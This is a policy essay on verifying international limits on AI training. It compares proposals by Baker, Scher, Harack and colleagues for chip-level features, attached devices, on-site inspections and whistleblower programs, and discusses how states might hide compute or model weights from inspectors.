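A state that kept inspectors waiting outside a data center, as Iraq did at the Irrigation Ministry, could delete files during the delay. This would be faster than burning papers and would produce no smoke for inspectors to see. The chips would still be there, but they would look the same whatever they had been used for.

Software leaves no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors found through environmental sampling at Varamin, years after Iran had cleaned the site. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A state could erase every trace at the data center and still have the finished model somewhere else. Closing the data center or destroying its chips would not undo the violation, whereas closing an enrichment plant would if it had not yet produced much uranium.

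Inspectors would therefore need evidence that the state could not destroy. Cryptographic commitments would help, because a state that filed one and then deleted the data could no longer produce data that matched it. Camera footage and power records would also help if copies were already outside the country. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Iraq shows the danger of this, since it looked guilty partly because it had destroyed its records. But under a treaty with commitments, every owner would know from the first day which records to keep, so a missing record would be harder to excuse.

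These records would exist only for declared chips. If inspectors reached a secret site after the chips had gone, they would have to rely on people who knew about the program. Because files are easy to copy, an employee who wanted to expose the program could smuggle out proof far more easily than Soviet or Iraqi scientists could.

### What the proposals promise, and how soon

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have six largely separate layers of verification. One uses features inside the chips and two use devices attached to them. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three could start soonest because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal and closely watched employees. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers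 solve a list of problems, and Baker and colleagues set no date for that.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think more is possible now. They write that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today, but they see no political will to do so and warn that progress in AI could undermine it. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had written that most of the methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. Physical inspections are the main exception, and the draft treaty relies heavily on them. Governments would gather nearly all AI chips into known buildings and let inspectors stay there.

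Harack and colleagues say that compliance with rules on what data centers compute can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design and install some attached devices within months.

The two groups reach different conclusions, "sufficient today" and "not verifiable today", largely because they ask different things of governments. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same data centers and that inspectors must not learn their secrets. The MIRI researchers accept some risk of leaks because they think superhuman AI could cause human extinction. A government that doubted the extinction risk would have little reason to let foreign inspectors live at its data centers.

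The groups disagree more directly about two of the methods. Harack and colleagues think the security features in some existing chips could be used quickly. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break those features, and note that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken similar ones made by leading companies. If a flaw were permanent, owners might have to replace millions of chips, and replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. On this point, the record of past failures supports Baker and colleagues' more cautious view.

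Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers of verification, while Harack and colleagues consider such methods useful alongside others but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Defectors and informants often provided the first strong lead on secret nuclear programs, which is a reason to give them a large role. But those leads came unpredictably and sometimes many years late, so a treaty could not count on having one in time.

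Agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks because their reports share authors. Aaron Scher helped write the two MIRI papers and the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage co-wrote that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Also, none of the full systems has been tested against a government trying to defeat it.

Having many layers of verification can also give false comfort. Several independent checks on the same thing are better than one, as the IAEA's experience suggests, but a cheating state will look for whatever inspectors check least well. If, to use invented figures, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a banned run on declared chips and a 40 percent chance of finding a secret site, the state will build the secret site, and the system's real chance of catching it is 40 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail first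 at finding hidden sites. They expect governments to manage the other two tasks, tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones, even under a fairly low limit.

Whether governments register chips before or after agreeing to a limit may matter a great deal. Iraq held back weapons in 1991, and a state would have less chance to do the same with chips if registration came first.

No limit would stay verifiable forever if training kept getting cheaper. Baker and colleagues think states should use the time before then to prepare defences against the AI systems that will eventually spread anyway. Scher and colleagues want to slow the fall in cost by also banning research that makes training more efficient. A new training method may be just a few pages of mathematics in one person's notebook, so their draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research ban.
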